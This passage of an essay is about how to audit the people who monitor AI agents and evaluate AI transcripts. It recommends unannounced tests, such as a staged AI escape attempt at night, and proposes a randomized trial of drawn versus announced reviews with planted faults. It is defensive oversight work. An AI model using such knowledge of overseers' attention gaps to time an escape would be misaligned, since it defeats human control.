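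Real-time overseers at a developer watch AI agents and can stop them. They need unannounced tests at unpredictable times, such as a staged escape attempt at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, because anyone can stay alert for a test they know is coming. If an overseer misses the attempt, the reviewer should find out why before blaming her. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If the alert never reached her screen, the reviewer can't judge her diligence from the miss. The reviewer should also ask what her manager rewards, since she is unlikely to investigate suspicious alerts if her targets depend on clearing them fast.

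Systemic oversight includes deciding whether the monitors still work and whether last year's tests suit this year's models. Reviewers need days to understand this work, and the people doing it can't fake a sound method by preparing for a week. Reviewers can therefore visit on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, and again after a major change such as a new kind of model. They should still wait until they arrive to choose which conclusions to test.

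Compliance reviewers usually check whether people did what the company promised, such as running a particular test before each release. Because the records already exist, a reviewer can publish the date of his visit and sample from everything since the last one. But he shouldn't announce which promises he will check. If staff know he will check only five, they can produce good paperwork for those and neglect the other 30.

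### A trial

A developer or regulator could test much of this within six months. Suppose 36 evaluators take part, from safety teams, government institutes and outside organisations. Each works for two months under each of three arrangements, in random order:

- **No review:** Evaluators know that nobody will re-read their work.
- **Announced review:** They learn at the start which three of their ten batches a reviewer will re-read.
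- **Drawn review:** They know that he will draw three of the ten by lot after they lock their verdicts.

Each evaluator reads 500 transcripts per period, in batches of 50. A coordinator plants ten known faults among the 500 and removes them before anyone uses the evaluator's results. Evaluators agree to this beforehand but don't know how many faults to expect. The reviewer spends the same time on both kinds of review and reports careless work to the same manager, so the two arrangements differ only in what evaluators can foresee.

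The main outcome is the share of all planted faults that evaluators flag in their locked verdicts, whether or not the reviewer re-reads the batch. Counting only re-read batches would favour announced reviews, because evaluators know in advance which batches will be re-read under that schedule. Researchers should also record false alarms and hours worked, and publish their analysis plan in advance.

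With 360 planted faults under each arrangement, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share found from 60% to 70%. That estimate assumes each fault is an independent test, which is somewhat optimistic because some evaluators are better than others. Having everyone work under all three arrangements removes part of that problem and makes the trial feasible in such a small profession. But habits may carry over. An evaluator who has just spent two months expecting random reviews may stay careful when the reviews stop, which would make the arrangements look more alike than they are. Researchers could check for this by comparing only the first two months, though with 12 evaluators per arrangement the comparison would be rough.

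If evaluators find more faults under randomly drawn reviews than under announced ones, with similar hours and few extra false alarms, the developer should adopt random draws. If they find more faults but also raise many more false alarms, the developer has to decide whether the extra faults are worth the time. If they find about 60% of the faults under all three arrangements, lack of motivation was probably not the problem, and the reviewer's time would be better spent working as a second reader.
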